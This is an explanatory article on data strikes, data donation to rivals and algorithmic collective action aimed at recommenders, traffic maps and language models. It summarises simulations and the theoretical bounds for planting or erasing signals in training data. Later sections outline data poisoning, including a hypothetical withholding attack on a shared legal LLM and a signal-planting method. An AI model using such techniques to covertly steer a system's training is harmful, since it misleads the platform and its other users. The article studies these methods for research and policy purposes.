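# Data strikes and other collective uses of user data to influence deployed learning systems

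## How user inputs reach a deployed model

A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Recommender systems, which choose songs, films or posts for each user, are learning systems, and navigation maps with live traffic largely are too. Both run on data that users produce, such as plays, skips, clicks, ratings and the movement of a phone along a road. Users who coordinate can therefore influence such a system by withholding their data, altering it, or giving it to a rival company.

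A collective is a group of users who follow a shared data strategy. Its size, written α, is the share of the data it controls, so a collective that produces two of every hundred ratings on a film site has α = 0.02, regardless of how many members it has. Its critical mass is the smallest size at which it reaches a stated level of success. How much a collective can achieve also depends on how its members' behaviour enters the system. The four main routes differ in whom they affect and how long their effects last.

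### Four routes into a system

A person's actions most directly affect that person's own results. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes the recommender that picks tracks on Yandex Music, a streaming service. At each request, the model processes up to 8,192 events from the listener's history of plays, skips, likes and dislikes. A live profile supplies the last 72 hours of that history, so a skip can affect the next choices without changing the model itself. The effect fades as newer events accumulate. After 2,048 of them the skip gets only shallow processing, and after 8,192 it drops out of the input. *Real-time and personalized product recommendations for large e-commerce platforms* (2025) describes a design in which a customer's actions do change a model, because the online shop keeps a small one for each customer. That model adapts after every five interactions, in about 100 milliseconds,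 and once a week the shop overwrites all the personal models with a newly trained shared one. In both designs, the immediate effect is limited to the person whose actions caused it.

Live pooling merges many people's inputs into one picture that everybody sees, and traffic maps are the main example. Google's navigation app Waze gives partners such as city traffic departments a feed that it updates every two minutes. Google's *Roads Management Insights overview* lists the same interval for customers who buy live speed readings, though the apps may refresh at a different rate. A speed reading is out of date as soon as newer phones pass. A driver's report of a crash or a pothole lasts longer, but Waze removes it once two drivers have answered "Not there" and nobody has confirmed it or commented. Wazeopedia's *Reporting Live Issues*, an undated volunteer draft, states that a report appears after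 30 to 120 seconds and usually lasts about 60 minutes. Waze sometimes holds a report back until a trusted driver verifies it, according to the technology news site Android Authority.

Map companies also keep pooled traffic data as a record of what is normal for each road. When the 2020 lockdowns changed traffic, Google adjusted its models to favour patterns from the previous two to four weeks (Lau, 2020, *Google Maps 101*). An unusual week could therefore affect forecasts for some weeks after traffic returned to normal.

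Retraining changes the model itself, so it also affects results for people who had no part in producing the data. The shop design above retrains its shared model weekly. *Monolith* (2022), an earlier recommender design, already sent updated parameters to the live system at intervals of minutes. Yandex delivers new weights (the numbers that training adjusts) every 10 minutes. The median time from a listener's action to a live model trained on it is 45 minutes, including 15 minutes to group actions into sessions. Filters for fraud and bots remove some sessions. The effect of retraining has no fixed end but weakens as later data change the weights, which can take a long time. Sona, for example, learns to rank partly by copying a larger "teacher" model that Yandex trained on a year of logs, so much of a listener's past data would still affect it after they stopped supplying more.

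Finally, a company can train a system on people's ratings of its outputs, which directly indicate which outputs were better. Yandex grades each track it has served as a like, play, skip or dislike, from best to worst, and trains the teacher on pairs of neighbouring tracks with different grades. If track *i* has a better grade than track *j*, and *s* is the teacher's score, training minimises −log σ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The penalty is large when the worse track scores higher and shrinks as the better track's lead grows. Yandex refreshes the teacher daily, so a like takes about a day to have an effect by this route, and its influence fades as slowly as that of other training data.

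One user action often affects a deployed system in several ways. Skipping a song can change the listener's next tracks within the session, the shared model within the hour and the teacher model by the following day.

The company decides how much a rating counts. In one live test, Yandex gave three groups of listeners, each 5% of users, rankings that put different weights on predicted likes. With no such weight, likes did not change significantly compared with the existing system; with a moderate weight they rose by 6.56%, and with double that weight by 11.93%. Users supply data such as likes and replies, but they do not ordinarily choose the system's objective, which is the quantity the company builds or trains it to maximise. On the social network X, the feed's ranking depends heavily on how likely a user is to engage with a post, for instance by replying, and a study reported by Stanford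 HAI found that the resulting feed drifts from users' stated values.

### How a recommender predicts taste

Suppose that four people rate films from 1 to 5, and that Ana has not yet seen the ghost story.

| | Heist film | Western | Musical | Ghost story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Carla | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

A simple recommender looks for people whose ratings resemble Ana's. It adds up the gaps between her ratings and each person's on the first three films, and gets 1 for Ben, 2 for Dev and 10 for Carla. It then averages the ghost story ratings from the two closest people, Ben and Dev, and predicts 4.5 for Ana.

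If Ben deletes his ratings, Ana's two closest matches become Dev and Carla, and the prediction falls to 2.5, even though Ana's own ratings haven't changed. If Ben and Dev instead both stay and change their rating of the ghost story to 1, the prediction falls to 1. In a service with millions of raters, one person leaving would change almost nothing, so the size of a collective matters.

Modern recommenders usually learn a list of numbers for each item instead of comparing rows of a table in this way. Items with similar audiences get similar numbers. Yandex starts from each track's sound and description, then adjusts the numbers using pairs of tracks that belong together. About 20 million of these pairs come from what people listened to over three months. Another 220 to 240 million come from tracks that its existing recommender had served in the same batch, so a large part of the training data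 already reflects an earlier system's choices.

### How a map infers congestion

A map company learns about most traffic jams from drivers who don't report them. Google's *The bright side of sitting in traffic* (2009) introduced the idea to the public. A phone with the map open sends its position as it moves, and successive positions give its speed, which Google combines with the speeds of other phones on the same road. Waze does much the same. According to the Waze feed specification, it compares the current average speed on a stretch of road with the free-flow speed, the highest it has measured there, and treats a large enough shortfall as a jam. To find unusual traffic, it compares the current speed with the historical average for that half-hour.

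A sample record in the specification shows how few phones may supply the data. On 18 April 2023, traffic on 839 metres of road in Cape Coral, Florida, was moving at 8.5 km/h instead of the normal 27 km/h. Waze counted twenty of its drivers there, one of whom had reported a standstill. Ten of those drivers would supply half of the data on that stretch of road, even though they would be a negligible share of the app's users in Florida.

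Google combines live speeds with historical patterns, information from transport departments, and drivers' reports of crashes or roadworks. It relies largely on current speeds for short trips, and more on historical patterns for the distant parts of long trips and for roads with few phones.

Drivers' reports have a less certain effect on routes. Waze tells its partners that road closures change routing, but that reported incidents only inform drivers. Yet its specification lists user reports of traffic as an input to jam detection, and on its help page *Report traffic*, Waze invites drivers to report congestion to improve routing nearby. Most likely, a pothole report only places a pin on the map, while a report of heavy traffic can help reroute cars.

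Both kinds of system also alter the behaviour they measure. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use the term performativity for the influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts. A platform gives a prominent place to a video it expects a visitor to like, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Traffic forecasts can have the opposite effect, because drivers crowd onto a road that the map shows as clear. A company that retrains its model therefore uses data that partly reflect behaviour the previous model caused. Retraining still settles on a stable model under certain mathematical conditions, including that people's data shift only a little when the model changes. A collective adds a deliberate shift in the data to the shifts that the model already causes.

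### Data as labour, and the three levers

The call for data strikes grew out of an argument about pay. The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl, and later Imanol Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues, proposed treating the data people generate online as labour rather than as "exhaust" from the use of technology. They argued that ordinary users' clicks and reviews help build profitable products, so users deserve payment. Posner and Weyl wanted "data unions" to bargain for it, and users organised this way could also strike. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) drew on this literature to define data leverage as the power users have over a company because its technology depends on data they produce. The paper named three ways to exert this power, which it called levers.

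In a data strike, a group withholds or deletes its data so that a system has less to learn from. Strikers may leave the service or keep using it. An Amazon customer, for example, can keep buying but stop writing reviews. In a boycott, the group stops using the service, so the company loses both its business and its data. Withholding affects only future data. Deletion also covers past data, but it requires a legal right to delete and some way to make the company retrain or discard models that have already learned from that data. As a precedent, Vincent and colleagues cite a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission forced a company to delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

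Data poisoning is putting chosen examples into training data to change the trained model's behaviour. In the framework, it is mainly meant to make the system perform worse, and examples range from sophisticated image alterations to playing music one dislikes in an empty room. Vincent and colleagues judged it the hardest lever to use and the most legally risky, since it is inherently deceptive. If the company finds and deletes the poisoned data, it still loses that group's data, which has the same effect as a strike.

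Conscious data contribution means giving data to a competitor of the company one wants to pressure. Northwestern University's *What if we could check Big Tech?*, a plain-language summary of the framework, gives the example of a group that downloads its browsing history and donates it to a start-up. Models gain most from their early data and less from each further batch, so a few thousand contributors may help a small firm a great deal, though losing them would hardly affect a large one. Vincent and colleagues considered this the easiest lever to use because nobody has to stop using anything. They left open whether a better-equipped rival would worry the original company.

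The more recent *Taxonomy of Collective Action in Algorithmic Systems*, by Common Ground Workshop, came from a session at the 2026 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). It groups these practices by whether people want to expose and contest harm, opt out, change how a system behaves, or obtain better decisions. All three levers fall under opting out, as do tools that stop image generators from learning an artist's style. Algorithmic collective action, in which a group coordinates changes to its own data to steer what a platform's model learns, falls under changing behaviour. These two groups overlap. The taxonomy places AdNauseam, a browser extension that clicks every advertisement, under changing behaviour, even though the workshop describes its effect as poisoning and Vincent and colleagues had treated it as a poisoning tool. Users can make the same clicks to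 escape a profile or to change how a system targets people.

### Four positions

Advocates of withholding data argue that companies depend on their users' data, and that a group able to cut off the supply gains bargaining power. They would use the resulting drop in the system's performance to press for a concession, such as better privacy terms or a share of the profits.

Researchers on algorithmic collective action hold that a group can influence a model's behavior by planting a pattern in its members' data that the model will learn, as well as by withholding data. Members who do this stay on the platform and pursue the outcome they want without waiting for the company to agree.

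Another position is that people harmed by a system may correct it from outside, even if they never signed up for it. They would use protective optimization technologies (POTs), which change the system's inputs or surroundings to reduce the harm without the provider's help.

Security researchers treat user inputs meant to influence a model as attacks. Examples include the shilling attack, which uses fake profiles or ratings to push an item up or down in a recommender, and the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many users. They think the provider should detect manipulated data and keep it out of training, because other users rely on the results.

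## The case for withholding data

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) tested the argument that users gain bargaining power by withholding data. They simulated strikes and boycotts against a film recommender and compared the damage each did.

### What a strike adds to a boycott

Vincent and colleagues distinguished consumer power from data labour power. Consumer power comes from people no longer buying or seeing adverts. If enough of them leave, the company may also lose its economies of scale. Data labour power comes from making the company's technology worse. Poorer recommendations reduce sales, and if quality drops far enough, other users may leave too. A boycott of a clothing company relies almost entirely on consumer power, while a boycott of a video site uses both.

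A data strike uses only data labour power, so strikers can keep using the service. Vincent and colleagues compared this to protesting against a low-price pizza chain while still eating its pizza. Boycotts have historically been easier for affluent people, but people who can't afford to shop elsewhere could still join a data strike.

There is good evidence that companies depend on data from the public. Vincent and colleagues cite an experiment by McMahon and colleagues, who removed Wikipedia links from Google's results and found that search became substantially less effective. It is less clear that a company would give in to demands because its system got worse. In his 2022 dissertation, Vincent called it a key assumption that a company may meet the demands of a group whose data greatly affects its system, but not those of a group whose absence it doesn't notice.

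MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* describes a possible success. In January 2021, millions of people deleted their WhatsApp accounts and moved to rivals such as Signal after Facebook announced that it would share WhatsApp data with the rest of the company. Facebook then delayed the change. Because these people left the service altogether, it is unclear whether Facebook would have responded to the loss of data alone.

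### How the simulations worked

Vincent and colleagues used two public datasets from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. The smaller, MovieLens 1M, has a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. The larger, MovieLens 20M, has 20 million ratings. They trained a recommender based on singular value decomposition (SVD), a method that learns a short list of numbers for each user and each film and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match.

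For each campaign, the researchers removed all the participants' ratings and retrained the recommender. They treated a striker as someone who deletes their account but keeps using the site as a guest, and a boycotter as someone who deletes their account and stops using the site. Because the recommender no longer has a striker's ratings, it ranks films for them by average rating.

Most of the simulated groups were random samples of users, in 16 sizes from 0.01% to 99% of the total. The researchers drew 250 samples of each size for the small dataset and 40 for the large one. A random group's share of the data is roughly its share of users, so a strike by 30% of users has an α of about 0.3.

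Standard accuracy measures cover only people who receive recommendations, so they miss the loss of a boycotter's custom. Vincent and colleagues therefore devised a measure called surfaced hits, which they calculated as follows:

1. Hold back a fifth of all ratings for testing, and repeat with a different fifth until every rating has had a turn.
2. For each user *u*, count the held-back films that the user rated 4 or 5. Call this number *n*ᵤ.
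3. Rank all of that user's held-back films by predicted rating and take the top *n*ᵤ.
4. Count how many of those films the user really rated 4 or 5. These are the user's hits, *h*ᵤ.
5. Add up the hits for all users and divide by the total number of films they liked: surfaced hits = Σ*h*ᵤ / Σ*n*ᵤ.

Suppose a user's held-back films include three she liked and two she didn't. If the recommender's top three includes two of the films she liked, she contributes two hits out of a possible three. If she goes on strike, the ranking by average rating might put only one film she liked in the top three. If she boycotts the site, she contributes no hits, but the three films she liked still count in the total. A person who likes many films has more influence on the result than someone who likes few, which roughly reflects the greater commercial value of heavy users.

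### Half of a small gain

With everyone's data, the recommender surfaced 77.4% of hits on MovieLens 1M. Giving everyone the same ranking, based on average ratings, lowered that by 1.4 points. A 30% strike lowered it by 0.7 points, to 76.7%, losing half the gain from personalisation.

A 30% boycott reduced surfaced hits to 53.9%. Most of the fall occurred because the boycotters no longer contributed any hits, which alone would have lowered the figure to about 54.2%. The other 0.3 points came from worse recommendations for the remaining users, because the system had less data to train on. On this measure, a boycott of a technology company does some harm that an ordinary boycott doesn't, but that harm is tiny compared with the lost business.

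Press accounts greatly exaggerated the strike's effect. MIT Technology Review reported that a 30% strike could cut the system's accuracy by 50%. Quartz wrote that Netflix's algorithm would lose half its predictive power if 30% of its subscribers, about 55 million people, deleted their data. Both mistook a loss of half the gain from personalisation for a loss of half the system's accuracy, although surfaced hits fell by less than 1%. Quartz also applied a result from 6,040 MovieLens users to Netflix, although the same strike had a weaker effect on the larger MovieLens dataset.

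| Effect of a 30% strike | MovieLens 1M | MovieLens 20M |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers | 1,800 | 41,400 |
| Gain from personalisation before the strike | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Share of the gain lost across all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Share of the gain lost by non-strikers | 25.4% | 4.2% |

A strike hurts non-strikers less when the dataset is larger because more users rate films alike. In the four-person example above, losing Ben's ratings changed Ana's prediction because only Ben and Dev shared her taste. If a thousand people had rated films as Ben did, 700 would remain after a 30% strike, and the recommender could learn the same pattern from them. On MovieLens 20M, non-strikers did not lose a quarter of their benefit until 77% of users were on strike.

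Strikers therefore account for most of the loss. If 30% of users give up personalisation completely, that alone removes about 30% of the total gain. Losses among the remaining 70% add roughly 18 percentage points on the small dataset but only about 3 on the large one. A company with a great deal of data would still serve worse recommendations to nearly a third of its users, which may matter to it, but everyone else would hardly notice.

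Vincent and colleagues also compared the effect of a strike with past progress in recommender technology. On the small dataset, a strike by 37.5% of users reduced the recommender's performance to that of a method introduced in 1999, which finds films with similar ratings. This sounds dramatic mainly because two decades of better algorithms had improved performance only slightly on this measure.

A 30% strike would also be hard to organise. Vincent and colleagues considered it realistic because surveys in Europe and the United States had found that 28 to 35% of consumers had boycotted or bought products for political reasons. But those surveys counted action against or in favour of any company, whereas a strike needs a similar proportion of one company's users to act together. The section "How many participants are needed?" covers later work on how small an effective group can be on large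 platforms.

### Strikes by like-minded users

A small strike may be more effective if its members share a taste. Vincent and colleagues used MovieLens 1M to simulate strikes by groups who shared an age bracket, gender, occupation, favourite genre or level of activity. For example, they counted someone as a horror fan if they had rated at least ten horror films, with an average rating of 4 or more. In each simulation, half of the group went on strike, and the researchers compared the effect on the other half with the effect on people outside the group.

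| Half of this group strikes | Change in surfaced hits for the other half | Change for people outside the group |
|---|---|---|
| Under-18s | −0.27% | −0.03% |
| Horror fans | −0.24% | −0.03% |
| Women | −0.38% | −0.09% |
| People aged 25–34 | −0.38% | −0.30% |
| Men | −0.71% | −0.64% |

Strikes by women, horror fans and under-18s hurt similar users between four and nine times as much as they hurt other users. These groups have more distinctive tastes, so the recommender relies on their members' ratings to predict what other members will like, and makes little use of those ratings for anyone else. In the earlier table of films, deleting the ratings of Carla, who loves musicals and dislikes heist films, would not change the prediction for Ana. Men, by contrast, supplied about three-quarters of the ratings in the dataset, so a strike by half of them affected almost everybody.

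The changes are small, but the benefit of personalisation is also small. Without it, the average user would lose about 1.8% of their surfaced hits. Women who did not join the women's strike lost roughly a fifth of that amount.

Distinctive taste doesn't fully explain the results. Vincent and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.55) between how far a group's choice of films differed from the average and how strongly its strike hurt similar users. When they compared only the rank order of the groups, the correlation fell to 0.18 and was not statistically significant, so a few unusual groups probably produced most of the pattern. In one case, a strike by half the artists slightly improved recommendations for the rest.

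The harm also depended on who went on strike. The most active tenth of raters caused 1.84 times as much harm to non-strikers as a random group with the same number of ratings, while retired people caused only about half as much as expected.

Harm to similar users can be useful to a strike's organiser. If horror fans make a film site worse for other horror fans, a rival site has a chance to attract them. But the prospect of this harm can also discourage people from joining the strike. Women striking against a company that discriminates against women would mostly make its service worse for other women, some of whom might have no good alternative.

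### From lost hits to lost revenue

Vincent and colleagues argued that even a 0.7-point loss could be expensive. They cited a 2015 paper on Netflix's recommender, in which Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported that personalised rankings increase engagement with recommended items two- to fourfold over unpersonalised ones and are worth $1 billion in revenue. If Netflix lost half the benefit of personalisation, and revenue fell in proportion, it would lose $500 million.

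The 0.7-point change may understate the effect in practice. The test ranks only films that people had already chosen to rate, and MovieLens users tend to rate films highly, so even a random ranking surfaces roughly 62% of hits. Real recommenders have to find a few suitable films among thousands, so personalisation may be worth much more in practice than 1.4 points. The share of that gain lost is therefore more useful than the raw change.

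Even so, the calculation depends on how revenue changes as recommendations get gradually worse, and outsiders don't have that information. The Netflix figure compares full personalisation with none. Customers might not notice losing the first third or half of that personalisation. The other figures Vincent and colleagues cited have the same limitation. Recommendations led to nearly 30% of YouTube views in 2010 and, by a McKinsey estimate, 35% of Amazon purchases, but these figures measure how often people follow recommendations, not how many sales a slightly worse recommender would lose.

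The researchers' later work gives another reason for doubt. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, noted that measures of this kind may not closely match users' satisfaction. They concluded that a small company could please its users with a recommender only partly as good as the market leader's. By the same reasoning, the leader could keep its users happy after a strike made its recommender somewhat worse.

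Vincent and colleagues described their 2019 estimates as a lower bound because they had left out people who might leave once recommendations got worse. The estimates are a lower bound only if the company does nothing in response. The paper acknowledged that companies could use their own, much richer data to simulate strikes and prepare for them. A company can also rely more on information that users can't withdraw. Yandex's music recommender, for example, starts from the sound and description of each track.

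### Giving the data to a rival

Conscious data contribution should need fewer people than a strike, because extra data helps a small company more than losing the same data hurts a large one. Vincent and Hecht tested this with two imaginary companies. Large Co. began with a full dataset, and Small Co. had only what volunteers gave it.

They used four tasks: predicting ratings on MovieLens 10M, predicting which items Pinterest users would interact with, sorting pictures into ten categories, and identifying toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. For each task, they trained models for the two companies with between 1% and 50% of users taking part, and averaged the results over five random samples. The picture and comment datasets did not identify users, so for those tasks they sampled individual pictures and comments instead.

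To compare the tasks, they defined a score called data leverage power (DLP). For a group that contributes data, with or without a strike, the score is:

DLP = (small − baseline) / (large − baseline)

Here "small" and "large" are the performance of the two companies' models, and "baseline" is performance with very little data or a simple method such as recommending the most popular items. Suppose the baseline accuracy is 0.5 and Large Co. achieves 1.0. If 10% of users give their data to Small Co. and its accuracy reaches 0.7, DLP is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. If those users also delete their data from Large Co. and its accuracy falls to 0.9, DLP rises to 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. For a strike alone, DLP is the share of Large Co.'s advantage over the baseline that the strike removes.

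The table shows the participation that Small Co. needed to achieve a given share of Large Co.'s improvement over the baseline, with no strike.

| Task | Half the improvement | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest recommendations | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Film ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Pictures | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Toxic comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

Vincent and Hecht tested only one participation rate below 5%, which was 1%, so the real threshold for half the improvement could be below 5%. With data from 20% of users, Small Co. predicted film ratings about as well as the best systems of 2008.

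Adding a strike made little difference. With 30% participation, it raised DLP by at most 0.05. With half of all users taking part, it added only 0.09 for toxic comments and 0.03 for Pinterest. Strikes looked weaker here than in the 2019 study partly because the main test measured each company's performance only for people whose data it still had. Large Co.'s result therefore excluded strikers, who suffer most of the harm.

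This way of testing also overstates how well Small Co.'s recommenders perform. When Vincent and Hecht tested them on a fixed sample of all users, performance rose only in proportion to participation, because anyone who had not contributed data got unpersonalised results. A film start-up with data from 20% of users could serve those people well, but each new customer would have to rate films before benefiting much. The picture and comment models did not have this problem, because their output does not depend on who is using them.

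DLP also counts an improvement at Small Co. as equivalent to damage at Large Co. That makes sense if the aim is to create a viable alternative, but the improvement will only help win a concession if Large Co. fears losing customers to Small Co. The simulations did not test whether any customers would switch. A strike may be the only option where a company has no competitor.

### Deletion and retraining

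Both studies assumed that when strikers deleted their data, the company retrained its model without it. The law may not require companies to retrain. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with some exceptions, and California's privacy law also allows deletion. But a company could erase someone's records and keep a model already trained on them, which Vincent and colleagues called "data laundering" in the data leverage framework.

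In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made a company delete its facial recognition models because the company had violated users' privacy. The case does not establish that a company acting lawfully must retrain its models whenever a user asks it to erase their data.

How a company normally trains its models may therefore matter more than the law. If it regularly builds a new model from its current records, deleted data will drop out at the next rebuild. If it keeps adjusting an existing model, the old data can affect that model for much longer. Strikers usually can't see which method a company uses. As Vincent told MIT Technology Review, only the company really knows how much a campaign has affected its system.

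Users also have to ask for deletion, and many people who leave a service don't. In a study cited by Vincent and colleagues of people who left the dating app Grindr, only a minority of those who deleted the app tried to close their accounts or remove their data. Deleting only part of one's history may also achieve little. Wen and colleagues, cited in the 2019 strike study, found that recommendations could stay as good or even improve when users filtered out some of their past preferences.

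Deletion matters less when a system needs fresh data. A new television series has no old reviews to delete, and live traffic maps need current speeds. In such cases, people can reduce the information available to the system just by no longer contributing.

### Withholding data from language models

Language models learn from far larger datasets than film recommenders do, so redundancy should protect them even better. The most direct test concerns website publishers rather than users. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, which is small for a language model. They trained one on a large collection of educational web text and the other on the same collection without the sites that, by January 2025, had told automated crawlers not to collect their pages. Excluding those sites removed 8% of the text.

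The model trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8% on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, which was not significantly different from the 42.5% averaged by the model trained on everything. Fan and colleagues then also removed articles from 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the text, and the average was 42.6%. Scores did not drop even on questions about political claims and changing facts.

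This is probably because other sites repeat the same information. Fan and colleagues searched for passages of 50 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) that matched text from the *New York Times* site. They found matches in 0.354% of documents before removing the opted-out sites and 0.267% afterwards. Much of the remaining matching text came from pages that had republished the newspaper's articles. Blocking crawlers from a publisher's own site does not stop them from collecting copies elsewhere.

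Specialist material was harder to replace. Without the opted-out sites, the model did worse on facts from tables and lists and was easier to mislead with altered facts. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues added different kinds of withheld material late in training, and medical sites made a noticeable difference to the model's knowledge. Withholding has more effect where few other sources contain the same information, as with horror fans on MovieLens.

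Security researchers describe the deliberate use of such gaps as an attack. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the example of a contributor to a shared legal model who withholds every document about one statute. The model would then give more wrong answers about that statute, or answer "I don't know" more often. This case is hypothetical, and according to the paper, the attacker would usually need some control over how the data are collected. Ordinary users rarely have that control. The results for publishers also do not show what would happen if chatbot users withheld their conversations or ratings.

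In his dissertation, Vincent expected larger models and datasets to make systems more resistant to strikes, though he thought some niches would remain vulnerable. He also pointed out that very large models cost too much to retrain repeatedly, so researchers may be unable to tell organisers how much harm the loss of, say, 1,000 people's data would do. Contributing data could become easier, however, because a small group might pool its data to fine-tune an existing large model (train it further for a particular purpose) without needing enough data to build one from scratch.

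## The case for coordinated changes to data

A large dataset protects a company from a data strike because the remaining users supply much the same information as the strikers did. It offers less protection against a group that adds a new pattern to the data. If the pattern appears nowhere else, a few hundred examples may be enough for the model to learn how to treat it, even among millions of other records.

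In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) built a theory on this idea and tested it on freelancers' résumés. They were mainly thinking of gig workers, whom platforms rank and score with learned models. They also pointed to social media users who shared screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, so that the site's algorithm would not promote the originals. They called their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because members change their own data to pursue interests that differ from the company's, but acknowledged that it is technically close to data poisoning.

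### Training on a mixture

In the theory, each person supplies one data point, consisting of features *x* and a label *y*. On a freelance site, *x* might be the text of a résumé and *y* the skill the site should recognise in it. P₀ is the distribution of the data people would supply if nobody coordinated.

A fraction α of these people form a collective and agree on a strategy *h*, which is a rule for changing one's own data. Each member replaces (*x*, *y*) with *h*(*x*, *y*). If P* is the distribution of the altered data, the company trains on this mixture:

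P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

The company fits the best model it can to the data it has, without trying to resist. S(α) is the success that a collective of size α achieves, and its exact definition depends on the goal.

### Planting a signal

A collective plants a signal when it teaches the model to connect a change that people can make to their features with a label they want. Let *g* be the change and *y** the label. For example, *g* might add an invisible watermark to a video, and *y** might mean "high quality". If *f* is the company's model, success is the probability that a randomly chosen person gets the label after making the change:

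S(α) = Pr[*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *y**], with *x* drawn from P₀

If members control both their features and their labels, each of them makes the change and switches the label, so *h*(*x*, *y*) = (*g*(*x*), *y**). For this strategy, Hardt and colleagues give a lower bound on success:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

The factor (1 − α)/α is the number of ordinary data points for each one from the collective. The other terms have the following meanings:

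- ξ measures how rare the signal is. At most a fraction ξ of ordinary data already looks like data with the signal in it.
- Δ measures how strongly that ordinary data contradicts the collective. For each input with the signal, take the probability of the most common label and subtract the probability of *y**. Δ is the largest of these gaps. It is 0 if *y** is already the most common label everywhere, and it can't exceed 1.
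- ε measures how far the learner is from optimal. An optimal model always picks the most likely label according to the training data. A model is ε-optimal if it picks the most likely label according to some distribution that differs from P by at most ε in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event.

Suppose a freelance site has 100,000 résumés, 1,000 of which belong to a collective (α = 0.01). One in 2,000 ordinary résumés already contains the signal (ξ = 0.0005). Of those, 90% have one other label and 10% have the label the collective wants, so Δ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the model is optimal, the collective's success is at least 1 − 99 × 0.8 × 0.0005, or about 96%.

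With only 100 members, the guarantee falls to about 60%. Rearranging the bound with ε = 0 shows that the critical mass for a chosen level of success, S*, is at most Δξ/(1 − S* + Δξ). For 90% success in this example, that is about 0.4%, or 400 résumés. If a tenth of ordinary résumés already contained the signal, the bound for 1,000 members would fall below zero and guarantee nothing.

### Why the bound holds

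The argument is simplest for an optimal learner, with ε = 0.

1. Take one input *x* that contains the signal. The model gives it whichever label is most common for that input in the training data. The collective adds αP*(*x*) to the total for *y**. Ordinary data gives any rival label a lead of at most (1 − α)P₀(*x*)Δₓ, where Δₓ is the gap for this input. The label *y** wins if the collective's contribution is larger than that lead.
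2. Divide the lead by the contribution and call the result *r*(*x*) = ((1 − α)/α) · Δₓ · P₀(*x*)/P*(*x*). Then *y** wins whenever *r*(*x*) is below 1.
3. Score a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The score is always at least 1 − *r*(*x*), because a loss can happen only when *r*(*x*) is 1 or more, which makes 1 − *r*(*x*) zero or negative.
4. Average the scores over the collective's altered inputs. The theory treats members as a random sample of users, so this average equals S(α). Weighting each input by P*(*x*) cancels the P*(*x*) in *r*(*x*), which leaves S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · ΣP₀(*x*)Δₓ.
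5. No Δₓ is larger than Δ, and the values of P₀(*x*) for inputs with the signal add up to at most ξ. Replacing the sum with Δξ gives the bound.

The third step is very loose, so actual success can be much higher than the bound. In the example, suppose the model couldn't tell the altered résumés apart. The collective's 1,000 résumés would then only have to outnumber another label's lead of about 40 ordinary résumés, so the model would predict *y** every time, even if the collective had only 100 members.

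The bound is reliable for an optimal learner, but not for a small collective facing an imperfect one. The definition of ε-optimal allows an error of ε across the whole dataset, and a small collective's data can fit entirely within that margin. If α is 0.1% and ε is 1%, the model the company would have trained without the collective still counts as ε-optimal. Yet for a sufficiently rare signal, the bound would guarantee nearly 99% success. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), which extends the theory to the competing groups discussed in "Who gains and who pays when groups act?", has no separate ε term in its bound; ε instead increases the penalty for using a common signal.

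### When members can't change their labels

Changing a label is often harder than changing features. A freelancer can edit a résumé, but a client might supply the rating attached to it. In that case, only members who already have the label *y** add the signal, and the others leave their data alone. The bound becomes:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − *p*)/(*p*α)) · ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

Here *p* is a minimum probability of *y** that holds for every possible set of features. If *p* is 0.1 in the freelance example, a 1% collective has guaranteed success of 55%, compared with 96% when members control their labels. Guaranteeing 90% success takes 4.5% of users instead of 0.4%. If *p* is 0.01, a 1% collective has no guarantee. Members can teach the model only with examples that have the right label, so when such examples are very rare, too few members can supply them.

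### Erasing a signal and steering training

A collective may instead want the model to ignore something, such as the length of a video or a sensitive personal trait. Here *g* removes that information, and success is the probability that the model's output stays the same without it, or *f*(*x*) = *f*(*g*(*x*)). Members keep their features but change their label to the one that is most likely given everything except the trait. Hardt and colleagues show that:

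S(α) ≥ 1 − (2(1 − α)/α) · τ − ε/(1 − ε)

τ measures how much, on average, the removed information changes the label probabilities. If τ is 0.001, about 2% of users can guarantee 90% success against an optimal learner, while the same guarantee requires about 17% if τ is 0.01. A signal is therefore easiest to erase when it hardly affects the prediction, which may also be when people have least reason to erase it. Erasure also leaves the other features in place, so if a person's postcode and job history reveal the same trait, the model can still treat people differently because of it.

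To choose the new labels, members need to know how features and labels relate across all users. They can estimate this by pooling their data, and a larger group gets a better estimate. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) develops bounds that a group can calculate from data it holds. It also adds the goal of "unplanting", or preventing the model from linking a signal to a particular label.

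The most ambitious goal is to choose the whole model. Companies usually train a model in small steps, using a gradient at each step to work out how to change the model's numbers to reduce its average error on the data. A collective can pick a target model and supply data whose gradient at that target cancels the gradient of the ordinary data, so that training doesn't move the model away from it.

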